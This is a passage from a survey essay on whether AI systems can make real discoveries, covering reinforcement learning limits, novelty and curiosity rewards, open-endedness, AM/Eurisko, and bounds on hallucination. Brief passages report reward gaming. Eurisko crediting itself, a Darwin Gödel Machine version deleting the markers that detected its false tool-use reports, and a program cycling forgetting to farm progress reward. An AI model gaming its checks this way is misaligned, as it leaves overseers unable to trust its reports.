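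This raises the suspicion that reinforcement only makes a language model do more often what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. They compared models before and after reinforcement on mathematics, programming and visual problems. These are the results for one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on competition mathematics:

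| Problems | Stage | Solved in one try | Solved in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | Before | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| Used in training | After | 42.5% | 64.3% |
| Held back | Before | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| Held back | After | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement greatly improved the first try, yet the trained model solved fewer problems in 256 tries than the model it came from.

Training on outcomes can make a model more reliable while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a model knows two methods and picks one at random for each attempt. Method A solves 60 problems out of 100, method B solves 10 of the others, and neither solves the remaining 30. On a single try the model averages (60 + 10)/2 = 35, and with many tries it solves 70. Method A earns rewards more often, so training favours it. If the model ends up always using A, it solves 60 problems on the first try but can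 no longer solve the 10 that need B, however many tries it gets.

Yue and colleagues found this kind of narrowing when they compared which problems each model solved. On a contest with 30 questions, a base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Because a model can reach a right answer by luck given enough tries, the researchers also read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. Among the hardest school problems the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one solution with sound reasoning.

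Imitation did raise the ceiling. A model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, solved more problems than its base model, no matter how many tries they were given. In these experiments, models learned more that was new to them from a teacher than from outcomes.

### Longer training

One reply is that the training was too short. *ProRL* (2025) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning enabled a model to solve some problems that the base model could not, even with extensive sampling. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, attributes such gains to long training combined with periodic resets of the model.

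*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), the largest check so far, is less encouraging. It compared 20 publicly released models with their base models, at eight attempts per problem, and split each change in score into three parts. *Finishing* means reaching an answer within the length limit. *Reliability* means getting a larger share of finished answers right. *Reach* is the number of problems that the trained model solves but the base model gets wrong in all eight attempts, despite finishing each one, minus the number for which the reverse is true.

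Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang examined 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and just five held up after further sampling and reading. When ProRL's second version was tested at the answer length used in its training, its entire gain in physics came from finishing more of its answers.

Yang's definition of reach is strict, though, because it excludes problems on which the base model sometimes hit its length limit. If those count as unsolved, ProRL's reach rises to 6.7 points. Most of the starting models had also already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so reinforcement may have had less to add. But *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller test on an ordinary base model. It examined 29 school arithmetic problems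 that a model got right only after reinforcement, and found that the base model could solve every one within 64 tries.

### New combinations of old skills

The stronger reply concerns tasks that the base model cannot do at all, even though it has mastered every part. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model made-up functions that transform strings of letters, then used reinforcement on problems that chained two of them. The model learned to apply chains it had not seen, including chains of more than two functions. Neither ordinary next-word training on the same data nor reinforcement on single functions taught it to do this. Yuan and colleagues argue in a blog post that reinforcement looks bad in comparisons that allow many tries mainly when the base model already succeeds often enough at the task to leave little to gain.

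*Select and Improve* (2026) found the opposite in a similar experiment with arithmetic. Reinforcement learning extended the model's chains from two steps to between three and five, but only if the model had first been shown examples of chaining. Without those examples, the model gained nothing, even though it could already do each step.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile the two results. The test used five-digit strings and two operations. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit (keeping only the last digit of the sum), so F followed by G turns 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. The problems required between two and four operations. These are the results for the model Qwen3-1.7B:

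| What the model learned before reinforcement | One try, before → after | 64 tries, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

In the second row, the model performs both operations perfectly but learns nothing, because it never happens to produce a complete solution that could earn a reward. In the third row, a few successes are enough for learning to start, and the score for 64 tries rises too. Repeating what the model could already do would not explain that rise. In the last row, most of the gain is in the first try, as in the experiments of Yue and colleagues. A different model, Gemma-3-1B, went from 0% to 48% on the first try without any combined examples. It could learn because, according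 to its training logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 practice problems by chance before reinforcement began.

These experiments leave open whether the combinations were absent from what the model had learned. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, could answer that because they wrote the entire training set, which consisted of chains of single replacements in an invented grammar. If "ae" may become "c" and "bc" may become "a", a model can reduce "bae" to "a" in two steps. The researchers limited the length of answers so that the harder problems needed shortcuts absent from the training data, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one step.

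On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 tries. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at those levels within 16 tries, and it reused the valid shortcuts it had found. The researchers also trained a model to imitate its own successful answers. It improved faster at first but then stalled, because a successful answer can contain invalid steps and the model copied those too. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures, making steps that are more common in failed answers less likely.

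The researchers then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, this time on simplifying logical circuits. The model learned one shortcut that no training problem had required, and used it correctly in 7 of the 9 circuits where they tested it.

This is the best evidence that learning from outcomes can produce a procedure that is new to the model, though the novelty is modest. The base model knew every step, and it struggled partly because the long route exceeded the permitted length. The shortcuts follow from the old rules in a few steps, much like the lemmas mathematicians use to avoid repeating a derivation.

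Results from larger models are consistent with this picture but do not confirm it. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised accuracy on linked triples from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. Those scores are averages over single attempts, so they do not show whether the base models could have solved the triples with more tries. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised scores at 256 tries, but with a teacher's guidance on the hardest problems.

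Evidence as of 2026 suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing abilities more reliable. It can also combine known parts into new procedures if the model sometimes succeeds by chance. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it is a weak guide to the largest systems.

How much the dispute matters in practice depends on whether a verifier is available. A model that solves an open problem once in a thousand tries has about a 64% chance of at least one success in 1,024. With a proof checker, someone can pick out that success, much as FunSearch's evaluator picked good packing rules from about a million attempts. Without a checker, nothing distinguishes the correct answer from about a thousand wrong ones. Making a rare success common can therefore determine whether anyone finds the answer, even though it may add no ability by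 the measure of Yue and colleagues.

### When the answer key is wrong

In Go the rules determine who won, but for most scientific questions a person has to supply the correct answer before a program can reward it, and that person may be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists, each with an answer that is easy to check and hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to run code, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under three dollars.

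Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the physicists corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every such case.

This was a test, but the same answer key could have been used for training. The model would then have received full reward for repeating the experts' mistakes and none for giving the correct answers instead. So a system that learns from outcomes can still learn its teachers' mistakes through the answer key. A disagreement with the key also doesn't show whether the model or the key is wrong. People had to recheck the calculations to find out.

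As far as the contributors knew, the correct answers were previously unpublished, but most were routine. Contributors often wrote problems by changing the conditions of a recent calculation, for instance by moving it from five dimensions of spacetime to four, and Chandra and colleagues describe the collection as "turn-the-crank" research. Some contributors had used AI tools on their problems, so a few solutions may have leaked. Astra also solved 46 problems without web access, which suggests it had memorised many of the published formulas it needed.

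The physicists chose every problem, and Chandra and colleagues think people are still needed to choose them. In their experience, current systems rarely switch to an easier and equally interesting problem when the original is too hard, and the new problems they propose focus on details that physicists find dull. Chandra and colleagues describe this as an impression they cannot quantify.

### Learning from experience, and who chooses the rewards

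In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, made the general case for relying less on human examples. They argued that human data cannot contain theorems and technologies that nobody has found yet, and that developers are running out of good human data. A system that acts in the world and observes the consequences generates new data for as long as it runs, and the data improve as the system does. They also wanted rewards to come from measured consequences instead of a person's opinion of a proposed action, because a person who undervalues a good idea will train the system to abandon it.

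Move 37 supports that last point. According to the 2017 blog post on the move, commentators needed time to get over their shock before they called it beautiful. If AlphaGo's reward had depended on strong players' first impressions of each move, training might well have discouraged such moves. Yue and colleagues also see promise in learning from experience, although they doubt that current methods give language models new abilities. They point out that a model usually gives one answer and receives one verdict, with no chance to try something, see the result and revise.

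People still choose the rewards, but they can set a goal without knowing how to reach it, so a system can discover methods they never taught it. AlphaGo's designers set the reward at +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. These rewards contained almost no information about how to play, so the program could find moves that the designers did not know.

A system that learns from outcomes still depends on people for its goals. Silver and Sutton suggested that people could state broad aims and give feedback while the system learns which measurements serve those aims, but people would still decide what counts as success. In FunSearch's work on bin packing, a rule that needed one more bin but revealed why the problem is hard would have scored lower, and the search would have had no basis for keeping it.

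## How can a system tell a promising novelty from noise?

Rewarding a search for doing something new, whether or not it gets closer to the goal, can stop it from discarding poor results that could lead to excellent ones. But random behaviour is usually new as well.

### Searching for novelty without a goal

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tried this on simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steers each robot, and an evolutionary program repeatedly copies the best networks with random changes. Usually, the program selects the networks whose robots finish closest to the exit. Distance to the exit is a misleading measure in the harder maze, because some dead ends lie near the exit and a robot has to move away from the exit to escape them.

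*Novelty search* ignores the exit. It compares each robot's behaviour with that of the current generation, and with an archive of earlier robots whose behaviour was unusual at the time. The score is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over i = 1 to k

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours. In the maze, a robot's behaviour is simply the place where it stops, and dist is the squared distance between two such places. With k = 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours scores (1 + 4 + 9)/3 ≈ 4.7, while one that stops 10, 11 and 12 units away scores about 122. This is much like the nearest-example method of novelty detection, except that the search tries to raise the score instead of sounding an alarm.

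On the harder maze, novelty search produced a robot that reached the exit in 39 of 40 runs. Selecting for closeness to the exit succeeded in 3 runs, and selecting at random in 4. Once earlier robots have stopped at all the easy places, a robot can only stop somewhere new if it can steer round walls, so novelty search favours navigation even though it doesn't select for it directly.

That argument depends on the maze being enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer boundary, robots could score as novel by wandering across empty ground in slightly different directions. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for the search that aimed at the exit. Success also depends on how a person chooses to describe the robots' behaviour. When the researchers described each robot only by its distance from the exit, robots in opposite corners could count as identical,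 and novelty search solved the original maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

Novelty search also doesn't detect success. It scores a robot only on how new its stopping place is, even if that place is the exit, so a separate test has to check whether a robot has reached the exit.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

A *curiosity reward* measures newness by surprise. The program learns to predict what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of its error. In the version that Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) studied in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, a network φ turns each image into a list of features, and a model f predicts the features that will follow an action. The reward for taking action aₜ after seeing xₜ is

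r = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Familiar places become predictable and stop paying, which pushes the program towards unfamiliar ones.

Burda and colleagues trained programs on 54 games and simulations, rewarding them only for encountering things they could not predict. One version scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games, although its training never used the points. A program playing *Super Mario Bros.* discovered 11 levels. It also learned to avoid dying, since death sent it back to the start of the game, which it could already predict. The researchers suspect this works partly because designers make games that show players new things as they progress. If so, the programs still benefited from human guidance built into the games.

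Maximising surprise fails when outcomes are random. Suppose a television switches to one of eight equally likely channels whenever the program presses a button. Even a perfect model gives the next channel a probability of only 1/8, so every press brings log₂ 8 = 3 bits of surprise, however many times the program has pressed before. An unexplored corridor may be more surprising on the first visit, but the surprise fades. A program that maximises surprise should therefore end up pressing the button repeatedly instead of exploring.

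Burda and colleagues built this trap in a nine-room maze with a reward only in the room farthest from the start. Without curiosity, the program never found the reward; with curiosity, it usually learned to reach it every time. Adding a television with a button that changed the channel slowed learning drastically, though some programs still learned to reach the reward reliably after long training. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes the program in this experiment as switching channels for ever, a stronger claim than the one in the original report.

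A model that is too simple, or that can't observe what controls the television's channels, makes the same errors whether the channels change at random or follow a rule. A program that measures only surprise therefore can't tell noise from a regularity it hasn't found yet.

### Rewarding progress instead of surprise

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published a version of the prediction-error reward in 1990, and within a year he had proposed rewarding the *reduction* in error instead. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, puts the idea in terms of compression. The program stores everything it observes and looks for the shortest description of it. Whenever it finds a shorter one, its reward is the number of bits saved. Suppose it has recorded 1,000 bits from each of three sources:

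| Source | Description before learning | Description after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dark room | 5 bits | 5 bits | 0 |
| Static | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 0 |
| A pattern not yet understood | 1,000 bits | 200 bits | 800 |

The program earns no reward from the dark room, which is fully predictable, or from the static, which remains unpredictable. It earns a reward from the pattern only until it has learned it. Schmidhuber reserves the word "discovery" for an unusually large reduction in the length of a description. His example is Newton's law of gravity, a short formula that greatly shortens the description of many falling objects. Einstein's theory shortened the description further by accounting for the deviations from Newton's predictions.

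A program can measure its learning progress on a source only after working on it, so it needs clues about where to look. In an example from Schmidhuber's *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (2010), every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box contains static. The program can learn that red boxes lead to progress and choose an unopened red box next.

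Compression progress is a better sign of discovery than surprise, because it shows that something formerly unexplained now has an explanation. But it still measures what is new to the model. A program trained without Varignon's theorem might save as many bits by finding it today as it would have in 1730, before the theorem was published. A lack of progress is also ambiguous, since the data may be noise or may follow a law that the program's present methods can't find. Well-encrypted text looks like noise to anyone without the key, and, as Schmidhuber notes, there is no general way to find the shortest program that produces a given set of data.

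*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes another remedy, random network distillation. The program predicts how a second network, with fixed random settings, will respond to the current image, rather than predicting what comes next. The same image always gets the same response, so the program eventually stops getting rewarded for watching a television with a limited set of channels.

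Progress can also fail as a reward if the program measures it itself. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Suppose a program forgets a pattern, losing 500 bits of compression, and then learns it again. If the reward counts only gains, the program can repeat this indefinitely and earn 500 bits each time. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) recommends counting losses as well, so that the cycle earns nothing. It also recommends measuring progress on a protected set of data that the program can't alter, because a program that measures progress on data it collects itself can end up improving on the wrong things. It proves that, with a suitably limited model, apparent progress can exceed real progress on the protected data only by a bounded amount, provided the program can't tamper with the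 test or use it often enough to memorise it.

### What makes a system open-ended?

Learning progress describes a single learner. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, use a similar idea to define a system that goes on producing worthwhile novelty. An observer watches the system's outputs one at a time and keeps learning to predict the later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's loss, or penalty for bad prediction, on output T after seeing the first t outputs, and E for the average over any randomness. The system shows *novelty* if

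for all t and all T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words, however far ahead the observer looks, a still less predictable output lies beyond. The system is *learnable* if

for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

so that seeing more of the past makes any given future output easier to predict. An *open-ended* system meets both conditions. The invented losses below show how a system can pass or fail:

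| System | Outputs seen | Loss on output 4 | Loss on output 5 | Loss on output 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Plain noise | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Random channel switching | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

A system shows novelty if the observer's losses rise along each row, and learnability if they fall down each column. With plain noise, the observer gradually learns how often each shade of grey appears, so losses fall down each column. But output 6 is no harder to predict than output 4, so the noise fails on novelty. When the television switches to unrelated channels, past channels don't help the observer predict future ones, so losses stay level down each column and the system fails on learnability. Losses rise along the rows only because each channel in the example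 is noisier than the last. If the channels were equally noisy, the system would fail on novelty too.

Both conditions cover an endless future, which nobody can observe, so Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness over a limited period. AdA, a Google DeepMind agent that practised in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, stayed open-ended for about a month of training before its novelty began to level off. POET evolves obstacle courses together with the walkers that cross them, and Hughes and colleagues expect its novelty to level off once the walkers can cross every course the simulator can produce.

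By this definition, a language model trained on a fixed collection of text is not open-ended for any observer who can model that collection. Like the static, its outputs come from one fixed distribution, which the observer eventually learns. A person may still be surprised for years, because nobody can remember that much text. The argument weakens if developers keep retraining the model, or if the model can build on its own earlier results while an outside check removes the bad ones.

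### The result depends on the observer

Whether a system meets the definition depends on the observer. An expert Go player could find AlphaGo's successive versions surprising and instructive. An observer who already knew perfect play would never be surprised by their results, and an average player would eventually stop learning from them. Hughes and colleagues accept this dependence and argue that specifying the observer makes the definition objective.

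Specifying the observer also settles what counts as interesting, because the loss determines which features of an output matter. A research student reading a laboratory's papers will probably ignore the font and attend to the methods. If the loss measured fonts, the laboratory might look open-ended because it kept changing its typesetting. Under this definition, somebody still has to set the standard of interest by choosing the loss.

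Hughes and colleagues find that the definition allows a system to be its own observer. They cite AlphaGo's games against itself as an example, and compare self-observation to a series of human "Eureka moments", each of which surprises the person who has it and helps lead to the next. They call the system's internal judge a *proxy observer* if its judgments of the system's outputs help to improve the system.

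If a system that judges its own outputs forgets earlier ones, it may fail to predict them when they recur and count them as new. If it can change its own loss, it can make almost anything look like progress. Hughes and colleagues therefore require that the loss be fixed without knowledge of the system, because otherwise an observer could discard the real outputs and invent some that satisfy both conditions.

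It could also miss whatever its own search never reaches. Other researchers trained programs to look for weaknesses in an AlphaZero-style Go system, and found winning strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. Years of apparent progress in self-play had not exposed these weaknesses. Neither condition requires truth, so a system that elaborated a false theory in ever more surprising but learnable ways would meet both.

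### AM and Eurisko

Programmers tried to build an internal measure of interest long before anyone proposed this definition. In 1976 Douglas Lenat described AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics. It began with 115 simple concepts, mostly about sets, and roughly 250 hand-written rules. The rules suggested tasks, such as finding examples or generalising a definition, and gave reasons why each might be worthwhile. AM combined the reasons for each task into a score and worked on the task with the highest score.

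The way AM arrived at the prime numbers shows how its rules worked. It already had the concept of a number's divisors, and one of its rules was to look at extreme cases, here numbers with very few divisors. Only 1 has a single divisor. The numbers with exactly two are the primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on), and those with three are the squares of primes (4, 9, 25, 49 and so on). AM then conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. It could not prove anything and relied on examples.

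Douglas Lenat's program AM rediscovered prime numbers, which have only two divisors. It also looked at the opposite extreme, numbers with unusually many divisors. These were new to Lenat, though Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied them in 1915. AM could not have told which concept was new to him, because its rules measured interest without reference to what any person knew.

AM's output then declined because the rules written for sets and simple arithmetic worked less well as its concepts moved further from those subjects. Lenat therefore designed his next program, Eurisko, to be able to change its own rules. He used it to design fleets for a naval war game set in space, and won a national tournament with them in 1981 and 1982. He regularly reviewed its results and removed bad ideas, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%. Eurisko also wrongly gave a high rating to one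 of its own rules, which had added its name to the list of discoverers of other successful rules.

The dispute over AM concerned how much of its success Lenat had built in. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that his published account did not match the program, and that some rules, including those behind the step from sets to numbers, looked tailored to particular discoveries. Lenat and John Seely Brown replied that year and conceded part of the point. They explained that AM wrote its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a language close to mathematical notation, so small random changes to a definition often produced another meaningful piece of mathematics. In other subjects the same kind of change would mostly have produced nonsense. On this account, the part of AM that judged new concepts had little noise to reject, because the representation had already removed most of it.

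### Language models as judges of interest

Lenat had to write his rules about what is interesting by hand. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, took them from a language model instead, reasoning that people often write about what they find interesting or dull. They tested the idea in Crafter, a simplified version of *Minecraft*. They mixed 15 tasks, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, with 90 dull variations ("collect 7 wood") and 1,023 tasks that the program could never complete.

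One program practised tasks at random, and another preferred those on which its success rate was changing. The third also asked the language model GPT-3 which tasks were interesting, and cut the chance of practising the others to a thousandth. These are the numbers of tasks each program learned:

| How the program chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | All tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
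| By learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| By learning progress and the judge's opinion | 14 | 82 |

When guided by learning progress alone, the program avoided the impossible tasks but wasted time on the variations, because it can get better at collecting seven pieces of wood. Learning progress therefore separates learnable tasks from noise, but not worthwhile tasks from trivial ones. Using GPT-3 as a judge added that second distinction and helped even on the dull tasks, presumably because the skills overlapped. But the experiment measures agreement with the researchers, who decided which tasks were interesting and gave GPT-3 some examples of how to choose.

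Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, removed the fixed list. In their system, a language model proposes a task for a simulated robot, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments, and writes the code for the world and the reward. The system then compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in an archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. Otherwise, the robot trains on the task, and the system records in the archive whether it succeeded. In one run, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6. In a longer run of 200 rounds without robot training, the proposals moved from the three static starting tasks to tasks with buttons, levers and moving platforms.

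Faldor and colleagues report that the system kept producing new and interesting tasks for as long as they could afford to run it. Their measure of progress counts a task only if a language model classifies it as interesting, so a language model proposes the tasks, filters them and helps to grade the result. The count would rise in the same way if the model acting as judge kept approving minor variations. A second measure is less circular. It places descriptions of the tasks on a map and counts the regions they occupy. The full system covered significantly more regions than versions without the archive or the judge. This is good evidence that the tasks were varied, but it doesn't show that they were interesting.

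The judge's taste also comes from people, which limits what it can recognise. A language model can identify a dull variation because many people have found such variations dull. It has less evidence for judging an idea whose importance nobody has yet appreciated, and might reject it for the same reasons people would. Faldor and colleagues think that such a judge might generalise beyond human data if it can consult a growing archive of discoveries, but they leave the question to future work. They also can't rule out that their system was recreating environments from the language model's training data, although they searched online and found no matches.

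### Separating what makes sense from what people would think of

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, try to loosen the judge's dependence on human taste. They note that language models asked for novel research ideas keep returning to familiar concepts, and they replace the single verdict of "interesting" with two scores. From 16,068 papers about language models they extracted 273 recurring ideas, which can form 3,353,896 combinations of three. One model, trained on which ideas occur together in papers, scores each combination's *coherence*. Another learns from authors' past work which ideas tend to go together in one researcher's output, and scores how likely it is that an existing community would come up with the combination. The reverse of that score is *unavailability*. The ranking is

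F = (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability

with both scores expressed in standard deviations from the average, and β set to 0.7 for the main comparison.

This is similar to listing AlphaGo's unlikely but highly rated moves, except that coherence measures only how much a combination looks like a published paper, not whether the combination succeeds. In blind evaluation, the selected ideas were more varied than leading language models' ideas, and people rated them about as highly as the best of those.

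In a harder test, Artiles and colleagues used only papers published before 2025 to predict which combinations would appear in 2025. Among the less than 1% of candidates they selected, such combinations occurred at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance. For strictly new combinations, giving weight to unavailability raised the rate to 3.24 times chance. The gap suggests that the scores are much better at predicting variations on earlier work than real departures from it. The test also can't count an idea as a success if no researcher had it in 2025, even though the method is meant to find such ideas. The method currently isn't open-ended, because its list of combinations is finite.

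### Newer systems and the question of levelling off

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), whose developers include Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune of the OMNI team, applies the archive idea to a program that rewrites its own code. It keeps many earlier versions, including mediocre ones, as starting points for later changes. Over 80 rounds, it raised its success rate on a set of real software repairs from 20% to 50%. This is better evidence of sustained improvement than of endless novelty, because the goal was a fixed test and the run was too short to show where improvement would stop. In a separate experiment, the goal was to stop the system from falsely reporting that it had used its tools. One version scored perfectly by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false reports. This is similar to Eurisko's self-crediting rule.

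Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, return to AM's subject with a different way of determining what is interesting. One part of their system proposes conjectures from data, and a sceptical part influences which data the first part receives. The system also takes account of whether the conjectures can be proved. Conjectures have to fit the data, survive counterexamples and allow a proof, and these requirements take the place of a rule or language model that states what is interesting.

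The researchers tested the system on a conjecture Leonhard Euler made in 1758, that the vertices, edges and faces of any polyhedron satisfy V − E + F = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a square picture frame, which has a hole, gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Mathematicians eventually repaired the statement with *homology*, a way of using algebra to count holes. Given data about surfaces and knowledge of linear algebra, the system recovered the central idea of homology. The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, and the results support their claim that the combination matters more than any single part.

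This answers one objection to AM, because the researchers tested each component's contribution instead of inferring it from a successful run. The other objection still partly applies, because they chose the surfaces and described them with matrices in a fairly modern form, which may have removed much of the noise in advance. The experiment also had a known end point, so it doesn't show whether the system would keep finding new concepts. Aggarwal and colleagues deliberately chose a rediscovery because mathematicians already agreed that homology was valuable, whereas interestingness is hard to spot and perhaps impossible to define, especially in a new idea.

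## Can new truths be separated from new errors without checking them?

Anything a model discovers must be missing from its training data, and so is most of what it makes up. Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how much a sample leaves out. Researchers have used it to explain why language models state falsehoods and, more recently, to estimate how much the models could discover.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

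A birdwatcher has recorded ten sightings: four sparrows, three robins, and one each of a wren, a heron and a kite. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet on the list is called the *missing mass*. The statistician I. J. Good published the standard estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of sightings, which here is 3/10.

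We can see why this works by crossing out one sighting and checking whether its species still appears among the other nine. It does for every sparrow and robin, but not for the wren, the heron or the kite. So in three cases out of ten, the crossed-out bird would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest. Ten sightings give a crude estimate, but the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, to around a tenth of a percentage point with a million sightings.

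For a language model, the sightings are the statements in its training data. A fact that appears there exactly once is a *monofact*. The monofact rate, written μ, is the number of monofacts divided by the number of training documents. It estimates the chance that the next true statement from the same source is not in the training data.

### Why a good predictor makes things up

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) used this estimate to explain why models produce falsehoods even when all their training data are true. They considered facts that follow no rule, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. They assumed that every document is true and contains at most one such fact, that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

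The result applies to *calibrated* models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense if, on average, the statements it generates with a given probability occur in real text with that same probability.

Suppose μ is 30% and there are a thousand false unseen statements for every true one. Unseen statements make up about 30% of real text, so a calibrated model also has to give them about 30% of its probability. But it can't tell which of them are true. About 0.03% of its output will therefore be unseen truths, and almost 30% will be falsehoods. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ,

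falsehood rate ≥ μ − miscalibration − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

where n is the number of training documents and there are at most e⁻ˢ true statements for every false one. The last two terms are tiny when the training set is large and truths are rare. Kalai and Vempala also constructed a nearly calibrated model whose falsehood rate is no higher than μ, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum in general.

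The minimum error rate depends on the kind of fact. If half of all posts about lunches describe a lunch that appears only once, a calibrated model will make up about half of the lunches it describes. Published books usually appear in many documents, so this argument does not explain why models have invented titles. It also does not cover facts that a rule can settle. A model that has learned to compare numbers can safely state that 17 is less than 124,398, even if nobody had written it before.

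A model can produce fewer falsehoods if it gives up calibration. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, achieved this by shifting probability towards facts that a model had learned well. But Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved a lower bound on the share of any model's unseen output that is false. If K is the largest possible number of true statements and |U| is the number of unseen statements, then under the same assumptions about facts this share is at least 1 − K/|U| in expectation, whether or not the model is calibrated and however large its training set. A model is certain to avoid falsehoods only if it never generates an unseen statement, but then it can't discover anything.

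Das and Srivastava also trained very simple models, which choose each word based on the few words before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of generated texts that were not in the training data closely matched the share that judges rejected. But the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, so the experiment measured nonsense more than falsehood.

### The assumption that leaves no room for discovery

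If every unseen statement has the same tiny chance of being true, no method can rank the true ones above the false ones without checking them. That assumption is reasonable for guesses about what strangers ate for lunch, but not for science or mathematics. A geometer who didn't know Varignon's theorem could sketch a few quadrilaterals and see that the midpoints of the sides are more likely to form a parallelogram than a square.

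The framework's definition of a falsehood causes another problem, because a statement counts as true only if the source of the training data could have produced it. Das and Srivastava note that a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates", in this sense, whenever it generates a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. A correct proof of an open problem would then count as a hallucination.

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They separated out a *frontier* of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but do not settle. Each is true with a probability between α and β, where α is above 0 and β is below 1. The other unseen statements are nearly all false and still fit Kalai and Vempala's assumptions.

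Let γ be the average chance of truth among the frontier statements that a model generates, counting each statement as often as the model generates it. Then

expected discoveries / expected errors on the frontier = γ/(1 − γ)

If γ is 50%, the model makes one discovery per error. If γ is 20%, the ratio is 0.2/0.8, or one discovery for every four errors. If γ is 90%, the model makes nine discoveries per error. Uzunoglu and colleagues regard research with odds that good as incremental, and more ambitious guesses have worse odds.

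This "exchange rate" is nearly true by definition, since any frontier output that isn't true must be false. The main assumption is that β is below 1, so that nothing on the frontier is certain. That is plausible for a new material, whose properties depend on facts outside the training data. It fits mathematics less well, because a theorem may follow with certainty from results already in the training data. Uzunoglu and colleagues count a statement as obvious, and therefore outside the frontier, if the training data settle it, but a theorem that follows from known axioms can still take a century to prove.

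### How monofacts limit discovery

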